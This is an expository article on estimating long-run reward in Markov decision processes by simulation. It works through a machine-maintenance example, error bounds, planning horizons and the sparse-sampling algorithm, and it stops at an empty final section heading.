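# Estimating Long-Run Reward by Sampling, and When the Estimates Are Good Enough to Choose By

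## The decision problem and what is being estimated

Sequential decision-making under uncertainty, a branch of decision theory and operations research, concerns choices made over many steps. Each choice brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes, partly by chance, the situation in which the next choice is made. Typical cases are replacing ageing equipment, reordering stock and dispatching taxis. The standard model, the Markov decision process, came out of operations research in the 1950s, when the mathematician Richard Bellman published the equation on which nearly all later methods are based. Economists, ecologists, engineers and machine-learning researchers now use the model.

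When a problem is small, a computer can work out the best choice exactly. When a problem is too large for that, the usual substitute is to randomly sample possible futures by simulation, add up the reward in each, and average the totals. This average has some error, and anyone choosing by it needs to know whether the error is large enough to change the choice and, if so, how much reward would be lost.

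### A machine, and the vocabulary it needs

Consider a machine that is good, worn or broken. At each step, the owner chooses whether to run or service a good or worn machine, but must pay to repair a broken one.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | run | 10 | good (0.7) or worn (0.3) |
| good | service | 0 | good |
| worn | run | 9 | worn (0.8) or broken (0.2) |
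| worn | service | 0 | good |
| broken | repair | −30 | good |

The three conditions are the *states* of the problem, and running, servicing and repairing are its *actions*. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number received immediately for taking action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. A problem with these parts is a *Markov decision process* if the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. If how the machine came to be worn also matters, for example because machines that have worn out twice break more often, the modeller has to add that history to the state, which increases the number of states.

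A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The machine runs with no fixed end, so plain sums of reward would grow without limit. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, keeps them finite by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. In this example γ = 0.9, so a reward of 10 counts as 9 today if it is earned at the next step and as 1.2 if it is earned twenty steps from now. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Economists usually treat γ as a fact about someone's preferences, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, whereas people in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions for long-run reward) often choose it as a setting that makes the calculation work well.

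The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when the policy π makes every choice. "Expected" means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a, regardless of what π would choose, and π makes every later choice. A star stands for the best policy, as in V*(s) and Q*(s, a). The best action in a state is the one with the largest Q*, so knowing Q* is enough to choose it. The difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions is the *action gap*, which measures how much room for error the choice has.

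These definitions involve infinite sums, but Bellman saw a way around them. Whatever the first step leads to, the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from there. So the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. It supplies one equation per state, and with γ below 1 and bounded rewards it has exactly one solution, so anyone who finds numbers that satisfy it at every state has found V*.

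### The exact answer for the machine

Here a guess and a check will do. Guess that the best policy runs a good machine and services a worn one. Then

V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 V(good) + 0.3 V(worn))

V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 V(good)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(good) = 10 + 0.873 V(good), so V(good) = 10/0.127 = 78.74 and V(worn) = 70.87. A broken machine has value −30 + 0.9 × 78.74 = 40.87.

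Running a worn machine once and then following the policy has the value 9 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 70.87 + 0.2 × 40.87) = 67.38, which is less than the 70.87 from servicing it. Servicing a good machine once has the value 0.9 × 78.74 = 70.87, which is less than the 78.74 from running it. Neither change helps, so the Bellman equation holds and these numbers are V*. The action gap is 3.49 in the worn state and 7.87 in the good state.

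A careless owner makes the mistake of running the machine when it is worn, because running earns 9 immediately, servicing earns nothing, and the machine survives four runs out of five. With so few states, we can also calculate the value of each of the four policies directly.

| Policy | V(good) | V(worn) | V(broken) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| run good, service worn | 78.74 | 70.87 | 40.87 |
| run good, run worn | 63.01 | 49.32 | 26.71 |
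| service good, run worn | 0 | 12.86 | −30 |
| service good, service worn | 0 | 0 | −30 |

The first row is the best in every column because a finite discounted problem always has a single policy that is best from every state. The second row shows how a small mistake grows with repetition. Running a worn machine once lowers the long-run reward by 3.49. Running it every time it is worn lowers the reward by 70.87 − 49.32 = 21.55, because the owner repeats the mistake about 6.2 times, in discounted terms.

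### Why the table gets too big

Larger problems have too many policies to list. Rawat recalls a 1960 example of Ronald Howard's with 50 states and 50 actions in each, which gives about 10^85 policies. Better methods work directly on the table of rewards and probabilities. *Value iteration* starts from any guess at V and repeatedly updates it at every state using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The table can also become a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Here the program finds the values V(s) with the smallest total that satisfy V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. For the machine, the program has three unknowns and five inequalities.

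Methods for solving such programs are very good. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding one among the "two big open problems in optimization". Yinyu Ye had proved in 2011 that such an algorithm exists for Markov decision problems with a fixed discount rate. The difficulty here is the size of the input table, which neither result reduces. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the computation needed for an exact solution is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, and is intractable when the state combines several variables.

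Each added variable multiplies the number of states. If the owner has twenty of these machines and one mechanic, who can service only one machine per step, the state has to list the condition of all twenty machines. There are 3^20 such lists, about 3.5 billion. Without the shared mechanic, the owner would have twenty separate small problems. Bellman called this growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality. His example was a ten-stage process with ten grid points per variable. Treated as a single optimisation, it needs 10^10 evaluations, which would take about 2.8 million hours at one per second.

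Rawat calculates how the curse of dimensionality affects a real model, John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine, which divides mileage into 175 grid points. At a billion operations per second, one sweep of value iteration takes 61 microseconds for a single bus, 3 days for three buses with a joint decision, and about 27 million years for five. Storing V for five buses takes 1.3 terabytes. The times are pessimistic because they assume that any state may follow any other, and a bus does not jump from low mileage to high in one step. A program that skipped the impossible transitions would sweep much faster, but for five buses it would still have to store 1.6 × 10^11 values.

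With N states, reading the input can take time of order N², and writing down a policy takes space of order N. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) therefore choose an action only for the current state, which is all the owner of twenty machines needs today. They prove that they can find a near-best action by randomly sampling a tree of possible futures, in time that does not depend on N but grows steeply with the number of steps ahead.

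### Simulators, averages and standard errors

A *simulator*, which theorists also call a generative model, replaces the table. It is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. Kearns and colleagues place it between a full table, which gives more information because it contains the probabilities themselves, and a single run of real experience, which gives less because nobody can rewind a real machine to try the other action, whereas a simulator can start from any state. For the twenty machines, the simulator is a few lines of code that draw one random number per machine.

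The estimate is the *sample average*, the mean of n independent draws of the quantity of interest. If a single draw has standard deviation σ, the sample average has standard deviation σ/√n, called its *standard error*. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws. In practice σ is unknown, so people substitute the standard deviation of the draws they have.

To isolate the sampling error, suppose the owner of a worn machine knows V* and has to simulate only the next run. Each draw gives 9 + 0.9 × 70.87 = 72.78 if the machine survives and 9 + 0.9 × 40.87 = 45.78 if it breaks. The draws have a true mean of 67.38 and a standard deviation of 10.8. Servicing the machine involves no chance and has the value 70.87.

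With one draw, the owner sees 72.78 four times out of five and wrongly decides to run. With ten draws, the standard error is 3.4, about as large as the action gap, and the owner chooses wrongly only if none of the ten simulated machines breaks, which has probability 0.11. In that case all ten values are equal, so the standard error the owner calculates from them is zero, even though the estimate is 5.4 too high. With a hundred draws, the standard error is 1.1 and the probability of a wrong choice is about 0.0003.

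A standard error describes only the random scatter of an estimate, its *variance*. An estimate can also have *bias*, systematic error that more samples of the same kind may not remove. If the owner cuts off every simulated future after five steps, more samples make the estimate converge to the value of those five steps instead of the long-run value.

### From an error in the value to an error in the choice

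A bad estimate of the value need not lead to a bad choice, because only the difference between the two actions' errors affects which one looks better. If the estimates for running and servicing a worn machine are both 20 too low, servicing still looks better by 3.49. If the estimate for running is 2 too high and the one for servicing is 2 too low, running wrongly looks better. Rawat gives a similar two-state example, in which a manager keeps or replaces an engine. Value iteration from zero picks the right actions from the second sweep onward, though the values at that point are still off by as much as 3.9, when the true ones are 5.3 and 4.3.

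What can one guarantee if the only known fact is the size of the errors? Let Q̂(s, a) be the estimates and suppose that every one of them lies within e of Q*(s, a). In some state s, let a be the truly best action and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

Q*(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) + e ≤ Q̂(s, b) + e ≤ Q*(s, b) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because b has the highest estimate. So in a single choice, the value of b is at most 2e below that of the best action. If the action gap is larger than 2e, b is the best action.

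Now suppose the owner chooses like this at every step, for ever. Call the resulting policy π, let z be the state where it loses most against the best policy, and let L be the loss there, V*(z) − V^π(z). The first choice at z, again called b, costs at most 2e. After that, both policies are in the same next state s′, and the remaining difference is the loss at s′, which is at most L and which discounting multiplies by γ:

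L ≤ 2e + γ Σ P(s′ | z, b) (V*(s′) − V^π(s′)) ≤ 2e + γL.

Solving for L gives L ≤ 2e/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee (1994) give this bound as a corollary in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightening an earlier result of Dimitri Bertsekas. With estimates of V* instead of Q*, and known rewards and transition probabilities, their bound is 2γe/(1 − γ), which is smaller by a factor of γ because the errors enter one step later.

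At γ = 0.9 an error of e in the estimates can thus cost up to 20e in the long run. On the machine:

- If e is below 1.74, half the smaller action gap, every choice is right and the loss is zero. The bound still allows a loss of almost 35.
- If e is between 1.74 and 3.94, the possible mistake is running a worn machine. Made every time, it costs 21.55 from the worn state, and the bound is 35 or more.
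- At 3.94, half the larger gap, the owner may start servicing a good machine. The machine stays good, the owner services it again, and the earnings are zero for ever. The loss is 78.74, and 2e/(1 − γ) is also 78.74.

So no bound that uses only e and γ can be tighter. The loss reaches the bound because the servicing mistake leads straight back to the state where the owner makes it again. Running a worn machine, by contrast, sometimes ends in a breakdown and a repair, which takes the machine out of the worn state for a while. Fresh sampling at each step also reduces the average loss. With ten draws, the owner chooses wrongly on 11% of visits to the worn state and loses about 0.37 per visit on average.

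The bound is hard to use because calculating e requires knowing Q*, the quantity being estimated. Singh and Yee point to a workaround due to Evan Porteus. If applying the Bellman equation once to the estimate of V changes it by at most δ at any state, then e is at most δ/(1 − γ). But finding δ exactly takes a sweep over all the states, which simulation was meant to avoid. The factor 1/(1 − γ) also tends to enter twice, once in e and once in the step from e to the loss. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) analyses a method that estimates a policy's value from simulated futures, improves the policy, and repeats this k times. If δ now bounds the error in each round and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the final loss is at most 2(3δ + γ^k)/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 that is 600δ plus a term that goes to zero as k grows.

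A policy can also fail completely at its task while losing little discounted reward. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes 50 steps, then with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9^50, about 0.005, and a policy that never gets there loses only that much. The way to fix this is to choose suitable rewards and a suitable discount factor before estimating anything.

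### Where the errors come from

Estimates of Q* have five sources of error. First, a simulation covers only a finite number of steps, its *horizon* H, and omitting later reward biases the estimate by at most γ^H times the largest possible value. Second, a finite number of samples makes the estimate noisy. Kearns and colleagues have to control these two errors in their proof. Third, the Bellman equation takes a maximum at every step, and taking it over noisy estimates adds an upward bias, because the largest estimate often belongs to an action with lucky draws. Fourth, many methods use an approximate number, the *leaf value*, for the reward beyond the horizon, which replaces the error from stopping early with any error in that number. Finally, the simulator may be wrong. Running a worn machine is the better action once its probability of breaking drops below about 0.071. If the simulator uses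 0.05 but the true probability is 0.2, the owner will run worn machines, and extra draws will only make that choice more consistent.

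## Choosing how far ahead to simulate

The machine runs forever but a simulation has to stop, so the owner must choose a horizon H. A longer horizon takes more computing, because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step, but a shorter one leaves out later reward.

### The reward beyond the horizon

Let V_H(s) be the largest expected discounted reward that anyone can collect from state s in H steps, counting nothing afterwards. An owner who follows the best H-step plan and then acts optimally collects V_H(s) plus γ^H times the value of the state the machine has reached, and this total cannot exceed V*(s). Conversely, the best long-run policy collects at most V_H(s) in its first H steps, and γ^H times the value of the state it reaches after that. So

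V_H(s) + γ^H min V* ≤ V*(s) ≤ V_H(s) + γ^H max V*

where the minimum and maximum run over all states. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, no state value is larger than Vmax = R/(1 − γ). The *truncation error*, the difference between V_H and V*, is therefore at most γ^H Vmax, and it is at most ε if

H ≥ ln(Vmax/ε) / ln(1/γ).

For the machine, R is 30, the cost of a repair, so Vmax is 300. Guaranteeing the value to within 1 takes 55 steps. An owner who already knew that V* is never above 78.74 could stop at 42. Each tenfold cut in ε adds only about 22 steps, but raising γ to 0.99 with the same rewards increases the horizon for ε = 1 from 55 steps to 797.

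Theorists use longer horizons when truncation is only one of several sources of error. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025) sets H at (1/(1 − γ)) ln(4Vmax/ε), which keeps the truncation error within ε/4 and would give 71 steps for the machine. That horizon appears only in the proof, and the method itself plans without one. Kearns and colleagues, however, cut their tree off at H. They want the long-run loss of a policy that re-plans at every step to stay below ε, so they limit the truncation error to ε(1 − γ)²/4. With ε = 1, that takes 112 steps on the machine. Even a tree with a single sampled outcome for each of two actions would have 2^112 branches at that depth.

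### The action settles before the value

These horizons guarantee the value, but the owner needs only the choice. For a worn machine, exact calculation with horizons of increasing length gives:

| Steps ahead | Run now | Service now | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | run |
| 2 | 10.08 | 9 | run |
| 3 | 12.48 | 16.86 | service |
| 4 | 18.77 | 22.07 | service |
| 10 | 41.47 | 44.96 | service |
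| no limit | 67.38 | 70.87 | service |

With one step, only the immediate rewards count. With two, the chance of a breakdown also counts, but the serviced machine has just one step left in which to earn its 10. From three steps on, servicing always comes out better, although its three-step value of 16.86 is far below the true 70.87.

The choice is right at three steps because both estimates are too low by nearly the same amount, 54.0 for servicing and 54.9 for running. Under the best policy, the machine is good about three-quarters of the time after a few steps, whatever the owner does first, so the omitted reward is nearly the same for both actions.

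The inequality above gives a test for whether H is large enough to choose between two actions. The error in each action's H-step value lies between γ^H min V* and γ^H max V*, so the two errors differ by at most γ^H (max V* − min V*). Once the calculated difference between the actions exceeds that amount, a longer horizon cannot reverse the choice. For the machine, state values differ by at most 37.87, and the test succeeds at 23 steps. An owner who knows only that rewards lie between −30 and 10 must allow for state values that differ by up to 400, and needs 46 steps. Three steps are actually enough, so the test is cautious even with the smaller spread.

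Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that every discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has a finite horizon beyond which the first decision is always optimal for the endless problem. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call the smallest such horizon the *turnpike integer*. For the machine it is 3. The theorem justifies the common rolling-horizon method, in which a planner solves a problem of H steps, takes the first action and solves again from the new state.

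### When a short look-ahead fails

The turnpike integer can be very large. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, give a three-state example where the choice is between a lump sum now and an income of 1 per step starting at the next step. At γ = 0.9 the income is worth 9. If the lump sum is 8.9, a planner needs a horizon of 44 steps to choose the income. If it is 8.99, the planner needs 66, and the number grows without limit as the lump sum approaches 9.

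But a planner who stops early in this example loses only 0.1 or 0.01, because the actions that take a long horizon to tell apart are nearly equal in value. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) proves more generally that, for a fixed discount factor and tolerance, the number of steps needed for a nearly optimal policy stays bounded however close the competing actions are.

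Looking only a short way ahead is dangerous when large consequences arrive late. Suppose the owner can save 1 today by skipping the oil, but the machine seizes ten steps later at a cost of 100. Discounted to today, that cost is 34.9. At every horizon up to ten steps, skipping the oil looks better by 1, but it actually loses 33.9. Kearns and colleagues use an extreme version in one of their proofs, a tree of H successive choices with a reward at only one of its 2^H ends. A look-ahead that stops before the ends gives an estimate of zero for every action.

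Looking further ahead doesn't always improve the choice, either. Feinberg and He note that value iteration can find the best policy, lose it, and find it again later. This happens in the oil example if an insurer pays out 400 ten steps after the seizure, which is worth 48.6 today. Skipping the oil is then truly better, by 14.8. Horizons of up to ten steps give the right answer, horizons of 11 to 20 steps give the wrong one, and horizons of 21 steps or more give the right one again.

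The turnpike integer also depends on the discount factor. The best policy for the machine changes at γ = 0.624. Below that value, the owner cares so little about breakdowns that running a worn machine is optimal. As γ falls toward 0.624, the actions become almost equally good, and the turnpike integer rises from 3 at γ = 0.9 to 5 at 0.63 and 6 at 0.625. Lewis and Paul, in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for all but some exceptional problems the integer goes to infinity near certain discount factors. They offer this as a caution to people who set a rolling horizon from a point estimate of γ.

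### A shorter horizon as protection against noise

All of this assumed exact probabilities. When a planner estimates them from data, a long horizon can make decisions worse as well as slower. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study a planner that counts observed transitions, treats the frequencies as the true probabilities and calculates the best policy for that estimated model. They judge the policy with the problem's discount factor, γ_eval, but the planner may calculate with a smaller γ. This shortens the horizon by giving later rewards less weight, instead of ignoring all rewards after a fixed step. A common rule of thumb equates γ with a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

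Their argument counts policies. Fix the rewards and let the transition probabilities be anything. At γ = 0, ties aside, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the largest immediate reward everywhere. As γ rises, the set of policies that are best for some probabilities never loses a member. With N states and k actions, it eventually holds at least k^(N−2) of the k^N policies, provided some states offer better immediate rewards than others. A larger set gives noise more chances to make a bad policy look best, just as a curve with many parameters can fit the accidents of a few data points. For rewards between 0 and R and n samples of each action in each state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

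R (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) √( ln(2Nk|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

where |Π| is the size of the set of policies at γ. The part without n is the price of short-sightedness and vanishes when γ = γ_eval. The part with n is the price of noise, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ therefore minimises the sum, and it moves up as data accumulate.

The bound is too loose to be useful for small samples. With ten states, two actions, R = 1, γ_eval = 0.99, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, planning at γ = 0.9 gives a bound of 90 for the loss from short-sightedness plus up to 117 for the loss from noise, but no policy can lose more than 100. The case for a shorter horizon therefore depends on the experiments.

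Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the states, and set γ_eval at 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each ten random actions long, which gave an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the true loss. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65. By the rule of thumb, that is a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for γ_eval. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern.

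Short horizons work well on random problems of this kind because each action can lead to half of the possible states, so its effect fades quickly. They can do worse on the machine problem. Suppose the owner knows everything except how often a worn machine breaks when it is run, and estimates that from ten observed runs. Planning with γ = 0.9, the owner chooses wrongly with probability 0.11, as with the ten simulated draws. Planning with γ = 0.6, the owner services the machine only after seeing at least three breakdowns in ten, and so chooses wrongly with probability 0.68. The lower discount factor gives more weight to the immediate reward of 9, and taking that reward is the mistake here. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) likewise cites earlier work in which a lower γ helped, with little data or large approximation errors, and other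 settings in which it hurt.

The data can help to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues split the observed transitions into three parts, planned on two with each candidate γ, and evaluated the resulting policy in a model built from the third, rotating the parts. Over 10,000 random problems, this method came close to the best of three fixed values (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every sample size, which no single fixed value did. They warn that a model built from few observations contains too little randomness, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

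Planning with a short horizon sometimes loses nothing because the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is above a threshold, called the *Blackwell discount factor*. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) compares short horizons with this threshold. For the machine it is 0.624, so planning at 0.7 with exact probabilities loses nothing even if the owner's true γ is 0.99. Below the threshold, the loss depends on how much state values differ and how strongly actions affect the next state, two quantities that Jiang, Singh and Tewari introduced in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. If actions do not affect the next state at all, looking one step ahead is enough.

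Lefebvre and Durand studied what happens when the planner cannot fully see the state. They took 10,000 random ten-state problems and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable observations. As observations became coarser, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall, and the loss from planning with a low γ shrank. They also trained agents with a standard learning algorithm to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, with ten agents per combination. Without noise, the largest γ, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some smaller values did better, and with heavy noise no value worked. Ten agents per combination on one simple task is weak evidence, and these agents learned by trial and error instead of planning with a model. The random problems are also forgiving.

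### Letting the computing time set the horizon

Limited sampling acts like limited data even when the simulator is perfect. Jiang and colleagues tested this with UCT, an algorithm that simulates many futures from the current state and concentrates them on the actions that look promising. They used RockSample, a task in which a robot searches a grid for valuable rocks and an episode lasts hundreds of steps. They tried simulation depths of up to 20 steps, with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision. The best depth was always intermediate, and it increased with the number of futures.

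A fixed depth that suits one problem can work badly on another. *LRTDP vs. UCT for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) compares two programs on the 80 problems of a 2011 planning competition. PROST, the competition's winner, used UCT with a fixed look-ahead of 15 steps, which its developers had tuned to do well across those problems. Kolobov and colleagues' program, GOURMAND, chose its own look-ahead. On a scale where 1 is the best result of any program and 0 is that of a random or idle policy, GOURMAND averaged 0.918 and PROST 0.861. Most of the difference came from two of the eight problem types. In Crossing Traffic, where an agent must take a long detour or risk being hit by a car, GOURMAND scored 0.905 and PROST 0.610. In Navigation, GOURMAND scored 1.0 and PROST 0.437. In both, the first few moves decide whether the agent arrives safely, and on some instances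 a 15-step look-ahead was too short to detect this.

Looking too far ahead did not hurt UCT, although Kolobov and colleagues had also expected it to, by leaving the algorithm far from an answer when time ran out. Three problem types needed a look-ahead of at most about eight steps, and PROST, which looked 15 steps ahead, won all three by margins of 0.14 to 0.16. They suspect that UCT found good actions there well before its value estimates converged, which would fit the machine's behaviour. Excess depth can hurt when samples are few, as in RockSample, so the result may not hold under tighter time limits. The two programs also use different algorithms, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the horizon.

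GOURMAND uses *iterative deepening*. It solves the problem for one step ahead, then two, then three, reusing the values from each stage in the next, and acts on the deepest stage it completes. In a full tree for the machine, each extra step multiplies the work by at most three, and when it does triple, all the shallower stages together take only half as much work as the last one. At the first decision, GOURMAND also records how long each depth takes. At later decisions, it divides the remaining time equally among the remaining steps, picks the largest depth that fits, and tries one step more if spare time from future decisions would cover it. Iterative deepening requires an algorithm that can detect when it has solved a given depth, which UCT cannot do because it keeps trying inferior actions.

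When next states are sampled at random, Kearns and colleagues suggest lowering the target error ε step by step until time runs out. Lowering ε raises both the depth H and the *width* C, the number of next states sampled for each action. Increasing H alone would reduce the truncation error but not the sampling noise.

Even when two successive depths give the same best action, simulating further ahead may give a different one. For the worn machine, running it comes out best at both depth one and depth two.

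## Building a sampled look-ahead tree

The look-ahead calculations for the machine used exact probabilities, so every step required listing all possible next states. In large problems, that list is too long to write down. If an owner runs twenty worn machines and each either survives or breaks, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible next states after one step. *Sparse sampling*, which Kearns and colleagues first published in 1999 and in journal form in 2002, replaces the list with a small random sample at every step.

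### The algorithm

The planner needs a simulator, the current state, a horizon H and a width C. To estimate the value of every action in a state s with h steps left, it does the following:

1. If h = 0, return zero for every action.
2. For each action a, call the simulator C times from s and keep the reward and the C next states.
3. Run this same procedure on each of those next states with h − 1 steps left, and take the largest action value that comes back as the estimated value of that state.
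4. Set Q̂(s, a) to r(s, a) plus γ times the average of those C estimated values.

The planner runs the procedure on the real current state with h = H and takes the action with the largest Q̂. When the real state changes, it throws the samples away and starts again.

Suppose a worn machine has two steps left and we draw five samples per action. Servicing leads to five good machines that can each earn 10 in the last step, so its estimated value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If four of the five sampled machines survive running, they can earn 9 each and the broken one gets −30. The average is 1.2, so the estimate for running is 9 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 10.08. That estimate is 17.1 if all five survive and 3.06 if only three do. The exact two-step value of running is also 10.08, because the true breakdown rate is one in five.

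The maximum in the third instruction lets the simulated owner respond to events, repairing a broken machine and servicing or running a worn one. The tree therefore estimates the value of choosing good actions after the first move. The maximum also makes the tree very large. With k actions, every node has kC children, and the bottom level has (kC)^H nodes. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives a modest example, with 10 × 4 children per node and a planner that looks four steps ahead. Choosing one action then means visiting 2,560,000 states.

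### Why the number of states drops out

The quantity (kC)^H does not depend on the number of states, because C does not have to grow with that number. This may be surprising, since a hundred samples cannot describe a distribution over a million next states.

The samples don't have to cover every possible next state, because the Bellman equation uses the distribution of next states only to compute an average. The error of a sample average depends on how much the averaged numbers vary and on the number of draws. Suppose the owner runs twenty good machines, each of which stays good with probability 0.7. A hundred simulated outcomes cover less than 0.01% of the possible lists of good and worn machines, but they estimate the expected number of good machines, which is 14, with a standard error of 0.2.

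The tree is useful for choosing an action only at its root state. Rawat contrasts this with drawing samples for every state in the problem, where the amount of work grows linearly with the number of states but only polynomially with the horizon.

### The proof

The proof bounds the error at one node, follows it up the tree, and then shows that no node's estimate is badly wrong. As before, R is the largest reward and Vmax = R/(1 − γ). For simplicity, we assume rewards lie between 0 and R.

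Start with an imaginary planner who knows V* and has to estimate only its average over next states from C draws. A *Chernoff bound* is an inequality showing that the probability of a sample average lying far from the true mean falls exponentially with the number of draws. Here the average misses by more than λ with probability at most

e^(−λ²C/Vmax²).

Shen checks the proof line by line in *Theoretical Analysis of A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning* and notes that the bound should include a factor of 2, because the average can be too high or too low. For non-negative rewards, the exponent has enough slack to absorb this factor at any useful width. If rewards can also be negative, the range of values doubles and C has to grow by a constant factor.

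The real planner averages estimates of V* instead of V* itself. Let α(n) be a bound on the error of the estimated action values with n steps left. With no steps left the planner returns zero, so α(0) = Vmax. With n + 1 steps left, the average would be off by up to λ even if the planner knew V*, and it is off by up to α(n) more because each number in it is only an estimate. Taking a maximum does not enlarge the error, since the largest of several numbers moves by at most α(n) if none of them moves by more. Discounting then multiplies the total by γ:

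α(n+1) = γ(λ + α(n)).

Unrolling this from the bottom of the tree to the top gives

α(H) = λ(γ + γ² + … + γ^H) + γ^H Vmax.

The last term is the truncation error from the previous section. If H is large enough to make it at most λ, the whole sum is at most λ/(1 − γ). The total error stays bounded because discounting shrinks errors from deep in the tree at each step toward the root.

All of this requires every average in the tree to be within λ. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. There are fewer than (kC)^H averages, so some average fails with probability at most

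(kC)^H e^(−λ²C/Vmax²).

A wider tree has more averages that could fail, but each is more reliable. The number of averages grows only as a power of C, while the probability that each one fails falls exponentially in C. A large enough C therefore makes the product of the two as small as desired, and how large C must be does not depend on the number of states.

A lecture on *online planning* from a course on reinforcement learning theory explains that the union bound is easy to get wrong here. A union bound over all states would be valid, but C would then grow with the logarithm of the number of states. The tree contains only a few states, but they are chosen at random, and a union bound does not generally hold for randomly chosen events. For example, if each of a million coins is tossed ten times, some will almost surely show ten heads, and anyone who picks coins after seeing the tosses can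 always pick one of those. Sparse sampling avoids this problem because the planner reaches each state before drawing that state's samples, so how it got there has no influence on whether those samples are representative.

It remains to turn accurate estimates into a good policy. If every estimate at the root is within λ/(1 − γ), the chosen action is at most 2λ/(1 − γ) worse than the best. With some small probability δ the samples are bad, and the choice may then cost up to 2Vmax. A planner that repeats this at every step for ever loses at most

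(2λ/(1 − γ) + 2δVmax) / (1 − γ).

Kearns and colleagues set λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4 and δ = λ/R, which makes this exactly ε. Their theorem therefore guarantees a long-run loss of at most ε from every state, with

H = ln(Vmax/λ) / ln(1/γ), rounded up, and

C = (Vmax²/λ²) × (2H ln(kH Vmax²/λ²) + ln(R/λ)).

### The theorem in numbers

In this example, there are two actions, γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the tolerated long-run loss is 1, a tenth of the largest possible value.

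| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vmax | 1/(1 − 0.9) | 10 |
| λ | 1 × 0.1²/4 | 0.0025 |
| H | ln(4,000)/ln(1/0.9) = 78.7, rounded up | 79 |
| Vmax²/λ² | 4,000² | 1.6 × 10^7 |
| Bracket in C | 158 × ln(2.53 × 10^9) + ln(400) | 3,427 |
| C | 1.6 × 10^7 × 3,427 | 5.5 × 10^10 |
| Bottom level of the tree | (1.1 × 10^11)^79 | about 10^872 |

No computer will ever build this tree, so the guarantee has no practical use as it stands. The table also shows why the tree is so large. The proof reserves half of the tolerated loss for bad samples. The other half, 0.5, has to cover a mistake repeated at every step, which leaves 0.05 per choice, 0.025 per estimate and 0.0025 per average. Estimating an average of numbers as large as 10 to within 0.0025 takes tens of millions of draws, and getting every average in the tree right at once multiplies that by more than three thousand.

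Even with the smallest C that satisfies the union bound above, 3.2 × 10^10, the bottom level has 10^853 nodes. The lecture's version of the proof divides the tolerance differently, which allows H = 61 and a width of 4.8 × 10^10, but the bottom level still has about 10^670 nodes.

Much of the excess comes from requiring every average to be accurate. Errors of opposite sign partly cancel when a parent averages over its children, but the proof does not account for this. The proof also has to cover every possible decision problem, including those where two actions are almost equally good and a reward at the very end of the horizon matters. The theorem therefore shows that a sufficient width exists and does not depend on the number of states, but it does not help choose a sensible width for a particular problem.

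### What a small width does to the choice

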